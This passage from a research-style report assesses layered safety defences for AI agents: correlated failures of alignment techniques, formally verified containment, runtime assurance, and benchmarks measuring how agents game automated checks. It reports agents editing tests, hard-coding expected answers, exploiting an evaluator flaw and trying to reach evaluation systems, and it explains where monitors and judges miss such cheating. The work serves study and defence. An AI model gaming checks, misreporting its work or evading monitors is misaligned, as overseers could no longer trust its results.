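Slowing a search for gaps protects a system less than stopping it. Many of the routers that CERT Coordination Center described had no limit on wrong PIN guesses. Technicolor, one of the manufacturers, locked its routers for five minutes after five wrong guesses, but found in its own test that an attacker could still try every PIN in about eight days. It then planned to lock them after ten wrong guesses until the owner intervened.

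A strict limit on refusals is practical only if the layers seldom refuse harmless actions. Four layers that each block 5% of harmless actions will together produce five refusals in about 27 such actions, so an honest agent would rarely finish a long task. Pausing the run for a person to review disrupts the work less than ending it, provided the person does review it.

### Dung and Mai's comparison of seven techniques

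The staged search takes it for granted that the layers have different gaps. Dung and Mai examined whether that is true of the main techniques for training AI models to be safe. They chose seven:

- **Reinforcement learning from human feedback** trains a model towards answers that people rate highly.
- **Reinforcement learning from AI feedback** does the same with ratings from another model, which follows written principles.
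- **Weak-to-strong generalisation** has a weaker supervisor train a more capable model.
- **Debate** has two AI systems argue in front of a human judge.
- **Iterated amplification** has a person split hard tasks into parts for weaker AI systems, then trains a stronger system on the results.
- **Representation engineering** finds and changes a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty.
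- **Scientist AI** is a proposed system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own.

They then listed seven conditions that might defeat many techniques at once. For each of the 49 pairs of technique and condition, they argued from the existing literature whether the condition would leave a non-negligible chance that the technique fails to provide safety. Collusion between AI systems, for example, threatens AI feedback because the model in training could cooperate with the model rating it. Human feedback avoids this problem because the ratings come from many people.

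| Condition | Techniques that Dung and Mai mark as failing |
|---|---|
| The model generalises from its safety training in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI |
| AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| The model pretends to share human goals from early in training | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering |
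| Training on a narrow bad task causes bad behaviour in many areas | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| AI systems collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Developers will not or cannot bear the cost of safety | Scientist AI, iterated amplification |

That makes 27 failures out of 49, with three more pairs unclear. The written analysis is somewhat harsher than the table. It describes iterated amplification as possibly prone to deception and collusion, and calls growing capability a failure mode of Scientist AI, which the table marks as unclear. Counting these as failures brings the total to 30. For representation engineering, however, the written analysis omits the dangerous generalisation that the table includes.

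The three cheapest techniques, human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation, all fail under five of the seven conditions. AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation have identical rows in the table, so on this analysis neither works where the other fails. Debate and representation engineering share only one failure condition, dangerous generalisation, and Dung and Mai recommend research on combining them. Scientist AI and representation engineering share none, but Scientist AI needs a new training method, and nobody yet knows whether it can be combined with the other techniques. Another layer also can't make up for Scientist AI's high cost, because developers who decline to pay for it won't have that layer at all.

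Dung and Mai tentatively conclude that today's techniques share many failure modes and that relying on them alone carries high risk, although they vary enough to make some combinations worth pursuing. Their marks can't be used to calculate a joint miss rate, because each mark indicates only that a failure is possible, and two techniques with the same mark might still fail on different cases.

The study also leaves out monitoring, safety evaluations and governance controls, which its authors expect to be useful in a stack because they work so differently. A locked file or a one-hour limit works the same way however the model generalises from its training. A language model that judges an agent's actions is less independent of the agent, because developers probably trained both with the same techniques.

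### Whether correlation matters against an adversary

Critics object that studying correlations between failures misses the main danger, which is that an intelligent adversary can make failures coincide when they normally would not. Such studies may therefore give false comfort about systems much more capable than today's.

Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, answered a similar objection about computer intruders. They argue that a system's owner doesn't know when the next successful attack will come, even though attacks are deliberate, so probability is the right tool for that uncertainty. They accept that intruders may exploit a hole intensively once they have found it, so the time until the first new intrusion should be treated separately from what follows. They also accept that statistics are close to useless for forecasting a one-off attack by a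 hostile government, but argue that a probability model can still show that one design is better than another over a wide range of assumptions.

The staged search suggests that the critics are partly right. If four layers have exactly the same gaps, a searcher gets past all of them in ten tries on average, and hiding which layer refused makes no difference. If the gaps are independent, the searcher needs between 20 and 10,000 tries, depending on the feedback. Strong correlation therefore still weakens layering against an adversary, and may weaken it more than it does against accidents. Yang warns that weak correlation does not guarantee protection, because an attacker can aim at the few actions that every layer misses.

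Choosing layers that make it hard for the searcher to keep partial progress would help more. Littlewood and Strigini call this "tailored diversity", and in a layered defence it means making each layer especially strong against the threats most likely to get past the others. For example, a rule layer that matches text may miss a command with unusual wording. If the next layer treats unusual wording as suspicious, the wording that got the command past the rules makes it more likely to be caught there. Designers can tailor layers this way only for gaps they already know about.

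The defender may also have an information advantage. *The solution to alignment is many not one* (2023) concedes that a powerful enough AI might break every layer at once, but argues that in practice it would not know exactly which defences were in place. This advantage shrinks each time a refused attempt reveals something about the defences. It may not exist if the agent can read its own monitoring code or if its training data described the defences.

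### Complexity, complacency and a jump in capability

Every added layer is also another piece of software that can go wrong. It may interfere with the other layers, need access to sensitive data, or make the stack too complicated for anyone to reason about. For example, Wi-Fi Protected Setup was meant to make home networks easier to secure, but its PIN gave attackers a new way in.

An extra layer can add more risk than it removes. Suppose that layers fail independently, and that each misses 10% of harmful actions and creates a 0.05% chance of a new route around the whole stack. Three layers then let through about 0.25% of harmful actions, four let through 0.21%, and five let through 0.25%. The fifth layer makes the system less safe because the first four leave so little for it to catch. The usual reply is to keep the layers simple and give them few powers. A gate that can only refuse an action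 has fewer ways to cause damage than one that can rewrite it. Removing the agent's access to a tool may even make the system simpler.

People may also relax when they trust the other layers. If a human reviewer who would miss 10% of harmful proposals when working alone starts to approve half of all proposals unread, their miss rate rises to 55%. Combined with three other layers that each miss 10%, this raises the joint miss rate from 0.01% to 0.055%, which is still better than the 0.1% without a reviewer. But if everyone relaxes and all four miss rates rise from 10% to 20%, the joint miss rate becomes 0.16%, which is worse than three layers at 10%. An operator who trusts the layers may also give the agent more dangerous work, which increases the number of harmful attempts or the damage each one can do.

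To guard against this, Arbital recommends designing the AI as if every barrier were absent or had already failed, and adding the barriers afterwards. Teams building the layers can do the same, each working as though its layer were the last. This habit is hard to keep up, particularly for a reviewer who has seen a thousand harmless actions in a row.

The most serious of these objections is that one jump in capability could defeat every layer at once. In the beta-factor model, this is a shared cause of failure, and adding more layers of the same kind does not protect against it. Dung and Mai mark four of their seven techniques as vulnerable to such a jump. A judging model and a human reviewer both need to understand what the agent proposes, so an agent that became too capable for one to follow might well be too capable for the other.

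Some layers depend less on matching the agent's abilities. A payment system can enforce a spending limit without anyone needing to understand the agent's plan, and even a clever agent can't use a network connection that isn't there. Even so, Arbital gives the example of an isolated computer sending radio signals through its memory activity, a channel that designers could easily overlook. Gradual progress would also give operators time to find out which layers were weakening. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* expects no single moment at which AI becomes generally capable, because abilities arrive unevenly. Uneven progress can still include a sudden gain in the one ability that matters to a particular set of layers, so operators would need to test the layers again before relying on them for each new model. Dung and Mai also suggest keeping alternative methods in reserve in case a problem such as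 resistance to being shut down becomes serious.

### Questions that argument cannot settle

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that everyone recommends layers but "nobody says what a layer is worth". We can work out by reasoning which quantities determine a layer's worth, but we have to measure their values. The staged search takes anywhere from 20 to 10,000 tries for the same four layers, and only an experiment can show where a real agent falls in that range. The experiment would have to count the agent's attempts against the same stack with and without informative refusals, and record how often it tries again after a refusal, since many agents may turn to a harmless alternative instead. The break-even point for a fifth layer depends on how often new safeguards introduce new faults, and the argument about complacency depends on how much less carefully people review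 when they know that other checks exist.

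## Restricting the search space and proving that the restriction holds

A search-space restriction, such as a locked file, can hold however clever the agent is. It is also ordinary software, which engineers can reason about far more precisely than about a language model, so it is better suited to proof than the other layers.

### From instructions to a typed interface

Restrictions differ in what has to go right for them to hold. This table lists six forms, roughly from weakest to strongest.

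| Form | In the overnight training run | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | `program.md` tells the agent to edit only `train.py` | The agent's compliance |
| Allowlist | The coding tool runs only the commands on a list | The list's author knowing everything those commands can do |
| Limited edit scope | The operating system makes every other file read-only | No route to those files through another program or account |
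| Least privilege | The agent's account has only the access that the task needs | Correct settings on every service the account can reach |
| Isolated execution | The trial runs in a sealed environment with no network connection | The software that enforces the isolation |
| Typed interface | The agent can only choose from a few fixed kinds of action and fill in the details | Every effect passing through the interface |

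The ranking is rough, because a typed interface that includes the action "run any command" restricts an agent less than a well-isolated machine does. Operators also usually combine several forms of restriction.

An instruction is weak because the agent has to apply it to itself. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) point out in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* that steering a model through its prompt gives no formal guarantee. They use a policy engine outside the model to check each proposed action against formal rules.

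A rule outside the model can still check the wrong thing. Many guardrails inspect an agent's tool calls, the requests it makes to run a command or use a service. *ActPlane* (2026) gives the example of an agent that saves changes to a code repository through a script it wrote earlier. The guardrail inspects only the request to run the script, so it doesn't detect the change. ActPlane enforces its rules in the operating system, where it can observe every program that the agent's programs start. This slows agent workloads by 1.9%, and by up to 8.4% when building an operating-system kernel.

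The principles behind restricting an agent are much older than AI agents. *NOMOS* (2026), which turns written policies into checks on tool calls, names three: check every access, keep the checking mechanism small enough to verify, and give each component the least privilege it needs. ElBendary (2026), in *Agentic AI Containment Architecture for Security Hardening*, adds "least agency", which limits what an agent may decide and specifies who must verify the decision before it takes effect. The overnight agent shows how this differs from least privilege. It can write to only one file, which is close to least privilege, but a hundred times a night it still decides alone what to try next.

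### Containment verification

Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, prove a restriction without assuming anything about the model's behaviour. They verify the agent framework, which is the ordinary software that turns a model's output into actions. Their method has five steps:

1. The designer defines a typed interface, a fixed list of the kinds of action that the framework accepts, such as reading a file or calling a tool.
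2. The proof treats the AI as a procedure with no known contents that may return any value of that type at any moment. Programmers call this a havoc oracle.
3. The designer writes an abstract model of the framework and a policy for it. The policy is a condition on four things: the state before an action, the action, the event that the framework emits in response, and the state afterwards.
4. A proof checker confirms that the abstract model obeys the policy under every possible sequence of actions. It checks the starting state, then checks that no single step can lead from a safe state to a violation.
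5. The checker confirms that every step the real framework can take matches a step of the abstract model, with the same action and a corresponding event, and that safety in the model carries over to the framework.

By the theorem, a framework that passes steps 4 and 5 never emits an event that breaks the policy, whatever the AI outputs. The proof is by induction. The starting state of any framework run matches the abstract model's, and each later step matches a model step with the same action, so the model has a run with the same actions. Every run of the model obeys the policy, so the framework's run does too.

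This argument does not depend on how capable the AI is, because the AI can only send permitted values and the proof covers all of them.

The theorem covers only events inside the framework. To extend it to the outside world, Moon and Varshney assume "effect exclusivity", meaning that every external effect available to the agent passes through the typed interface and appears in the model as an event. If the agent can also reach the network through some other program, the system is unsafe even though the theorem is still true.

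Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, a 100-line framework, with an interface of four kinds of action. They proved that the agent can read files only inside its workspace folder, call only tools on an allowlist, and take no more than a set number of steps. The step limit is a resource budget, so one proof can cover two layers of defence.

Such proofs used to require long manual work by specialists, but this one took little effort to produce. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the specifications and proofs, and Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, verified them. Over four runs on two example agents, Dafny took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through the program, and each run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process). The interface had only four actions, though, and Moon and Varshney leave open whether the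 method will scale to frameworks with dozens.

### What a proof covers in the overnight run

Suppose an operator rebuilds autoresearch around four actions: read a file, replace text in `train.py`, start a trial, and stop. The policy allows reads only inside the project folder, edits only to `train.py`, and at most 100 trials. A proof like Moon and Varshney's would show that no model output can make the framework edit `prepare.py` or start a 101st trial. The policy would correctly allow the halved batch size.

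But starting a trial runs `train.py`, which the agent has rewritten. That code can open files or contact addresses without going through the interface, so effect exclusivity fails. Moon and Varshney warn that an interface with a general command line reduces the guarantee to whatever the command line permits, and running code the agent wrote has the same effect. The operator must also isolate the trial or monitor what the code does.

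*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) takes the second approach. Its monitor runs each command in a disposable layer over the file system and records its system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system. A proxy holds outgoing network requests. The monitor translates this activity into eleven kinds of abstract action, such as copying a file or uploading it, and compares them with a policy written in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. If the policy permits the actions, the monitor makes the changes permanent. Otherwise it discards them.

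Tether also tracks where information has gone. In one example, an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory into the report, and runs the same upload command again. Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second, because copying the inventory also copied its "sensitive" label. Sistla and colleagues proved that seven properties of their 24-rule policy hold for action sequences of any length. For example, data labelled secret never enters the agent's working memory, and no data reaches a blocked address.

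A rule about information flow might stop the leak of held-back text into the training data, which got past every automatic layer in the original overnight run. The operator would label that text and forbid the training process to read it. But in autoresearch the same process trains the model and computes its score, so it has to read the text, and a monitor of system calls can't detect how the program then uses it. The operator would first have to move scoring into a separate process. The rule would then be easy to enforce, but someone would still have to think of writing it.

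Rules about which files an agent may change and which addresses it may contact cannot determine whether a permitted change is harmful. An edit might lower the error score while making the trained model more likely to repeat private passages from its training data. The rules would allow it because it changes a permitted file and contacts no outside address. ElBendary separates "structural integrity", which fixed rules can verify, from "semantic safety", which depends on meaning. Sistla and colleagues accept that no formal monitor can stop a malicious change to code in a permitted file. They estimate that 28.2% of the agent runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in another need a language model to inspect the content.

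### Overriding a complex controller with a simple one

Control engineers faced a similar problem before language models existed, because they wanted to use controllers that were too complicated to verify. Their solution, runtime assurance, lets the complicated controller run until it is about to do something unsafe.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a case from 2016 in which a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn and the F-16 dropped more than 9,000 feet in under ten seconds. An automatic system predicted a collision with the ground, levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft up, without needing to determine why it was diving.

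The Simplex architecture is the best-known version. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) traces it to the need to test new controllers safely on critical equipment. A high-performance controller normally runs the system while a monitor checks whether it may continue. If not, a simple safe controller takes over. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and reward, engineers often call such a mechanism a shield when they use it during training.

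The monitor has to act while the safe controller can still succeed. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It has broken no rule yet, but no brake can save it. They therefore define a safe set C_S inside the larger set of states that break no rule, such that a system which starts in C_S can stay there:

x(t₀) ∈ C_S implies x(t) ∈ C_S for all t ≥ t₀

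Here x(t) is the state of the system at time t. If the monitor keeps the system inside C_S, the guarantee holds for any main controller, so engineers need not repeat the proof when they replace the controller. That would suit an agent whose underlying model changes every few months.

The difficulty for AI agents is finding a safe controller. In the overnight run, the controller can restore the last good version of `train.py`. Nothing can reliably recall a payment or an email, so the only safe fallback for those actions is to refuse them beforehand. Tether keeps more actions recoverable by holding their effects until the policy approves them.

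The original Simplex design also requires a backup controller that engineers have proved safe and a trustworthy decision module. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) drops the first requirement, and its guarantee holds even if the backup controller is faulty. But any such guarantee applies to a mathematical model of the machine, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that it no longer holds when the real machine deviates significantly from the model. Aircraft have good models because their physics is well understood. For driverless cars and similar machines that rely on machine learning, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends runtime assurance as a complement to testing and proof, since none of these methods can anticipate everything in an open environment.

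*Towards guaranteed safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending the idea to AI systems in general, using three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

Containment verification has the same three components on a much smaller scale. Its world model covers one framework, its specification is a policy about files and tools, and its verifier is Dafny. Containment doesn't establish whether a permitted change does harm. A richer world model could in principle do so, but for the overnight run it would have to predict how an edit to the training code affects the finished model's behaviour, and what people then do with that model. Nobody has a model of either that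 is accurate enough to support a proof. Modelling only a few kinds of action makes a proof possible but leaves out most of what people mean by harm.

### Wrong specifications and trusted components

A proof establishes only that software meets its specification. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) finds that many systems can strictly enforce a formal policy, but that translating written intentions into such a policy remains an unsolved problem. Existing systems typically have a language model do the translation and don't validate the result. The translation can't be validated directly, because ordinary language leaves open which data count as sensitive or which sites count as trusted.

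Moon and Varshney's experiments show how a specification can fail without any visible error. One of their example agents reads documents from an approved list, but the specification template had a field for tool calls and none for documents. When the language model writing the specification had access to the agent's code, it left the tool-call field empty. The rule "every recorded tool call is on the allowlist" was then true because there were no recorded tool calls. Dafny accepted the proof, and so did three automatic checks meant to catch weak specifications. When the model did not have access to the code, it used the tool-call field to represent document reads, so the rule placed some restriction on the agent.

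Specifications can also be too narrow. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes an Airbus A340 that lost power in two engines over Europe in 2005 although it had plenty of fuel in other tanks. An independent device monitored fuel levels, but the warning computer ignored its alarm unless both fuel-control computers had failed. The error was in the requirements, so checking each component against them would not have found it. Littlewood and Rushby recommend monitoring properties close to the safety of the whole system, such as how much fuel is in each tank. In the overnight run, "held-back text never reaches training" is a better property to enforce than "only `train.py` changes".

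Every proof also has a trusted base, the components that the proof doesn't cover but that must work correctly. For PocketFlow, these include the policy, Dafny and its compiler, the code that converts the model's raw output into typed actions, the Python runtime, the operating system and the hardware. Moon and Varshney mention a flaw in the Linux kernel that went undiscovered for almost a decade, and they recommend placing an isolated environment underneath the verified framework.

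Tether's trusted base includes the component that interprets system calls. Sistla and colleagues had another AI agent try to get past the monitor and repaired the gaps it found. Over three versions, the agent's success rate fell from 40% to zero. The gaps were in the interpretation of system calls, so the system had been unsafe even though the proofs about the policy were correct.

Shared services leave another gap, because a proof can cover what an agent sends to a database without covering what the database does next or who else reads the result. In the experiment by Askarbekuly and colleagues, agents used a service of this kind, a shared memory, to leave notes for later runs. Tether can't yet track information through databases or background processes, though it can block both.

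### What tighter restrictions cost

Blocking databases is an easy way to get a stronger guarantee, but it also prevents any legitimate task that needs a database. Even autoresearch's mild restriction rules out some useful work, because an agent that can't edit `prepare.py` can't improve the data preparation.

Sistla and colleagues measured part of this drawback on two collections of recorded coding work. Tether blocked all 344 attacks and stopped 4.7% of 1,590 harmless runs. Auto Mode in Anthropic's Claude Code, which uses a language model as a judge, blocked 91.6% of the attacks and stopped 9.7% of the harmless runs. Tether's perfect score probably overstates how well it would block other attacks, because the 344 attacks include only those whose every action Tether can observe and model, and the researchers refined the policy on recorded runs from the same benchmarks. Even on fresh cases,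 blocking all 344 attacks would show only that the miss rate is probably below 0.9%.

Of the 74 harmless runs that Tether stopped, 50 involved edits to protected files that the task hadn't asked for, which a person might want to know about. Tether stopped another 17 because commands such as a search through every file on the machine incidentally opened secret files. Tether treats every file a program opens as one it has used, which keeps it from missing a flow of information but also produces false alarms.

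When attacks are rare, most alarms are false. If one run in a thousand is harmful, and the monitor stops every harmful run and 4.7% of the others, about 98% of the runs it stops will be harmless. An operator who gets tired of false alarms may loosen the policy.

Writing a policy that is both strict and usable takes a lot of work. Sistla and colleagues note that practical policies for SELinux, an access-control system for Linux, took about five years to develop. Language models may shorten this process. The rules that Mondl and colleagues generated automatically covered substantially more of a written medical policy than earlier hand-coded rules, although wider coverage doesn't establish that the rules mean what the policy's writers intended.

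### Why a proved layer contributes differently

A layer such as a language model judge misses some of the actions it should catch, and these tend to be the same difficult actions that other layers miss. A proved layer misses nothing within its scope if the proof and its assumptions are right, so the uncertainty is about whether they are.

Littlewood and Rushby worked out what this means for a pair of safety systems. Channel A is complex and sometimes fails. Channel B is simple enough that it may be perfect, meaning that it will never fail however long it runs. They assume pessimistically that an imperfect B fails whenever A does, which gives:

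chance that both fail ≤ C + P_A × P_B

P_A is the chance that A fails on a given demand, P_B is the chance that B is imperfect, and C covers causes common to both, such as a misunderstood safety requirement. P_A and P_B can be multiplied, unlike the failure probabilities of two ordinary layers, because whether B is perfect doesn't vary from one action to the next. A's failure on a hard action therefore gives no information about whether B is perfect.

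Littlewood and Rushby suggest 1 in 100,000 for C, 1 in 1,000 for P_A and 1 in 100 for P_B, which gives about 1 in 50,000. They acknowledge that nobody has experience in estimating the chance of imperfection. In *Modeling the probability of failure on demand*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later extended the approach to a channel that is only "quasi-perfect".

Adding a proved layer to a stack can greatly reduce the share of harmful actions it misses. In the earlier example, four layers jointly miss 6.9% of harmful actions because a tenth of those actions are hard for all of them. A fifth layer of the same kind lowers the figure to 6.2%. A proved layer that covers all these actions and has a 5% chance of being imperfect lowers it to about 0.34%, ignoring common causes of failure. That figure is an average over two cases. If the layer is perfect, no harmful actions get through, but if it is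 flawed, as much as 6.9% may still get through.

Repeated attempts also affect the two kinds of layer differently. A stack that independently misses one harmful attempt in 10,000 will almost certainly miss at least one of 100,000 such attempts. With the proved layer, the chance that any covered action ever gets through stays at or below 5% however many attempts the agent makes, again leaving aside common causes. Littlewood and Rushby's formula assumes randomly selected demands, and a searching agent can push P_A towards 1 by concentrating on what the other layers miss. But whether the proved layer is sound is fixed when the run begins, provided the agent can't modify that layer. If the layer has a flaw, a persistent search may find it, and every agent running the same software will have the same flaw.

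This applies only to harms the specification covers. Suppose the hard tenth of harmful actions consists of damaging edits to a permitted file, which look like ordinary work to every judge. The proved layer allows all of them, so the joint miss rate stays at 6.9%.

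## Experiments on automated verification

A restriction can control which file an agent edits, but not the quality of its edits. In an optimisation loop, an automatic check evaluates the edits, sometimes thousands of times in one run. Most experiments on how agents get past such checks use programming tasks, because researchers can detect a program that only appears to work by running it on new cases.

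### What a pass establishes

| Check | What a pass establishes | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Visible tests, which the agent can run while it works | The output is right on those cases | Any other case, especially if the agent fitted its work to the tests |
| Held-out tests, which the agent never sees | The output is also right on some unfamiliar cases | Cases that neither set of tests covers |
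| Proof checker | The output meets a formal statement in every case | The statement may not express what its author wanted |
| Judging model | Another model found the output acceptable | The judge may be mistaken, or may believe a bad explanation |

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) distinguishes proof checkers, which never accept an invalid proof, from tests and judging models, which sometimes accept incorrect work (a false pass). *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) points out that no check on the output catches a mistake in the specification.

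A test is held-out only if the agent does not see its results during the run. Autoresearch's held-back text is therefore a visible test, because the agent sees each score before it chooses the next edit. An operator who wants a held-out test needs a second set of text and should use it only after the run has ended.

### Why selection finds a check's errors

Suppose a system generates 10,000 candidates for a hard problem and only ten are correct. An automated check that accepts every correct candidate and 1% of the incorrect ones would accept ten correct candidates and about 100 incorrect ones, so about 91% of the accepted candidates would be incorrect.

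More generally, if a share p of candidates is correct and the check wrongly accepts a share f of the rest, then:

share of accepted candidates that are correct = p / (p + (1 − p)f)

The number of candidates doesn't appear in the formula. A run ten times as long finds ten times as many correct candidates and ten times as many false passes. The odds are the same for a loop that stops at the first pass. In the example, such a loop stops after about 91 candidates on average, roughly one night of autoresearch, and the candidate it accepts is probably wrong.

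If the problem were easier and half the candidates were correct, only 1% of those accepted by the same check would be false passes. A check's record on easy work is therefore a poor guide to how far it can be trusted on hard work.

Stroebl and colleagues tested this by having models write programs until one passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, then running the accepted programs on a much larger set. Weaker models produced more false passes, and many of them could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many times they were resampled. When the researchers applied a penalty for each false pass, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computation was free. Problems that take many attempts tend to be the hard ones, where p is low. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) had found the same obstacle. Repeated sampling produced rare correct answers, but simple methods of picking them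 out performed poorly.

Resampling treats all passes alike, whereas an optimisation loop keeps the highest-scoring candidate and builds on it. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) describes a search in which an agent had to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. Early in the search, the agent produced a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. A later candidate only stored the expected answers to the visible tests. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones, and the search selected it over the genuine compiler.

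### From evolved controllers to graphics software

Researchers who evolved programs through variation and selection met this problem long before language models existed. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects their anecdotes, including cases where evolution exposed bugs in their own code. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) retell one from 1998 in which a search for a way to land aircraft earned a perfect score because an arithmetic error in the simulator turned an extremely large force into zero.

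The best-known case with language models came in February 2025, when the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that wrote CUDA kernels, small programs for Nvidia graphics processors, and claimed they ran 10 to 100 times faster than standard PyTorch code. Outside analysts could not confirm the speed-ups. According to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), the company then admitted that the system had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluation code, which in some cases let it avoid the correctness check. In the fuller statement reposted in Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer*, Sakana apologised, credited readers with finding the problem, and said it had strengthened the evaluator and was revising its paper.

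Its follow-up, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), showed that kernels could achieve fake speed-ups of 50 to 120 times on the older benchmark and introduced a more robust one. The original archive of about 30,000 kernels still needs to be used with care. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) screened out kernels that gamed the evaluation before comparing its own results with the archive.

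### Tests that nobody can pass honestly

An agent can get a high score by cheating, so ImpossibleBench uses tasks that can't be passed honestly. Zhong and colleagues took tasks from two existing programming benchmarks and changed the tests to contradict the written specification. For example, the specification might imply that the answer is 2 while the test requires 3. They told the agents to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. Any pass therefore means the agent violated the specification.

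GPT-5 passed 76% of tasks from real software projects in which one test answer had been altered. It passed 54% when the tests openly contradicted each other, perhaps because that kind of mistake is easier to recognise. It passed only 2.9% of short, self-contained puzzles with one altered answer. Some agents edited the tests, and others wrote code that behaved differently when tested. These figures describe what agents do when they can't succeed honestly, so they aren't estimates of how often agents cheat in ordinary work. A pass also doesn't establish intent, since an agent may sincerely take a faulty test as a clarification of the task.

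Faulty tests also occur by accident. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found in *EvilGenie* that nine of 154 programming problems had tests that rejected valid answers or broke the stated rules. OpenAI's Codex hard-coded the expected answers on four of those nine problems and on one of the other 145. Anthropic's Claude Code did so on three of the nine and three of the 145. Nine problems is a small sample, but the difference is large enough to suggest that repairing faulty tests is an easy way to prevent some cheating.

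### Cheating when honest work would succeed

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) studied the more usual situation, in which a task has an honest solution but also a shortcut. The tasks involved several steps, such as cleaning data and then training a model on it. Among 13 models, the share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, built on the same base model but with much less reinforcement learning, had a rate of 0.6%. Reinforcement learning may well explain the difference, though the two models' later training also differed in other ways.

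Thaman then made the tasks harder to complete honestly but left the shortcuts unchanged. The exploit rate rose for all 13 models, including from 11.8% to 19.6% for OpenAI's o3 and from zero to 1.8% and 1.2% for the two Claude models. The two Claude increases are too small to be reliable individually, but a model that never cheats on an easy test may still cheat on a harder job.

Zhong and colleagues, by contrast, found that agents cheated more on the impossible versions of easier tasks. The two results are compatible. Honest work cannot succeed in ImpossibleBench, so an easier task mainly makes it quicker to find a way round the tests. In Thaman's experiment, a harder task takes more work to solve honestly but no more work to cheat on.

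More recent models still cheat. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a study of tasks in which models must break into simulated computer systems while staying within set rules. An automatic monitor read the full record of each attempt. All five models sometimes tried to break the rules. The rate was 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview, according to ThreatCluster's *AI Models Caught Cheating in Cybersecurity Evaluations* (2026). These rates are lower bounds because the monitor misses some cases. The study found no clear link between capability and cheating. In one evaluation that was unsolvable because of a configuration error, a model tried to reach AISI's own evaluation systems through an outside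 service and set off a security alert.

Cheating can also make a model's abilities almost impossible to measure. METR, an independent evaluator, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) estimated about 11 hours when it counted cheating as failure and over 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. Excluding the attempts with cheating gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust. An operator who relied on the raw pass rate would have judged the agent far more capable than one who counted cheating as failure.

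### How well held-out tests and judges detect it

SpecBench measures the difference between an agent's pass rates on visible and held-out tests. Its 30 tasks range from a small file parser to an operating-system kernel. The visible tests cover features one at a time, and the held-out tests combine them in ways the specification requires. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code's pass rate was 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the held-out tests, whether it used Karpathy's loop or either of two other search methods. With Codex, Karpathy's loop produced the largest gap of the three. The worst gaps grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size, although size predicted the gap only loosely.

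Zhao and colleagues call this difference the "reward hacking gap", a rather strong name given that deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent wrote features that worked separately but failed together. The distinction matters for judging the agent's intent, but much less for deciding whether to install the program, because it would have passed the visible tests either way.

Longer searches didn't reliably close the gap. Showing the agent more demanding tests shrank the gap on a database task from 35 points to 9, but widened it on the compiler by 25 points. These tests seem to narrow the gap when the agent could do the work but had no reason to, and may widen it when the work is too difficult.

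Held-out tests sometimes pass incomplete solutions and fail honest ones. In EvilGenie, three of Claude Code's partial solutions passed every held-out test because the tests didn't cover the cases where the solutions failed, and a few honest solutions failed on a single unusual case. GPT-5 did better as a judge. On the problems with sound tests, it raised one false alarm and missed no known cheating, although the whole collection had only 12 confirmed cases.

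In ImpossibleBench, judging models detected 86% to 89% of the cheating on short puzzles but only 42% to 65% on tasks from real projects. One judge, Claude Opus 4, accepted a solution because the agent had presented the wrong behaviour as necessary for compatibility with older software. At these rates, a judge would miss 35% to 58% of the cheating on complex work, and possibly more if it shares errors with the agent's model.

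Asking the agent what it did is even less reliable. In AISI's experiments, models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. They often wrote nothing about it in their reasoning either. Thaman found an explicit rationale in 72% of exploits by models that showed their reasoning, so a monitor reading only the reasoning would miss the other 28%.

### What reduced cheating, and at what cost

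| Change | Effect on cheating | Effect on honest work |
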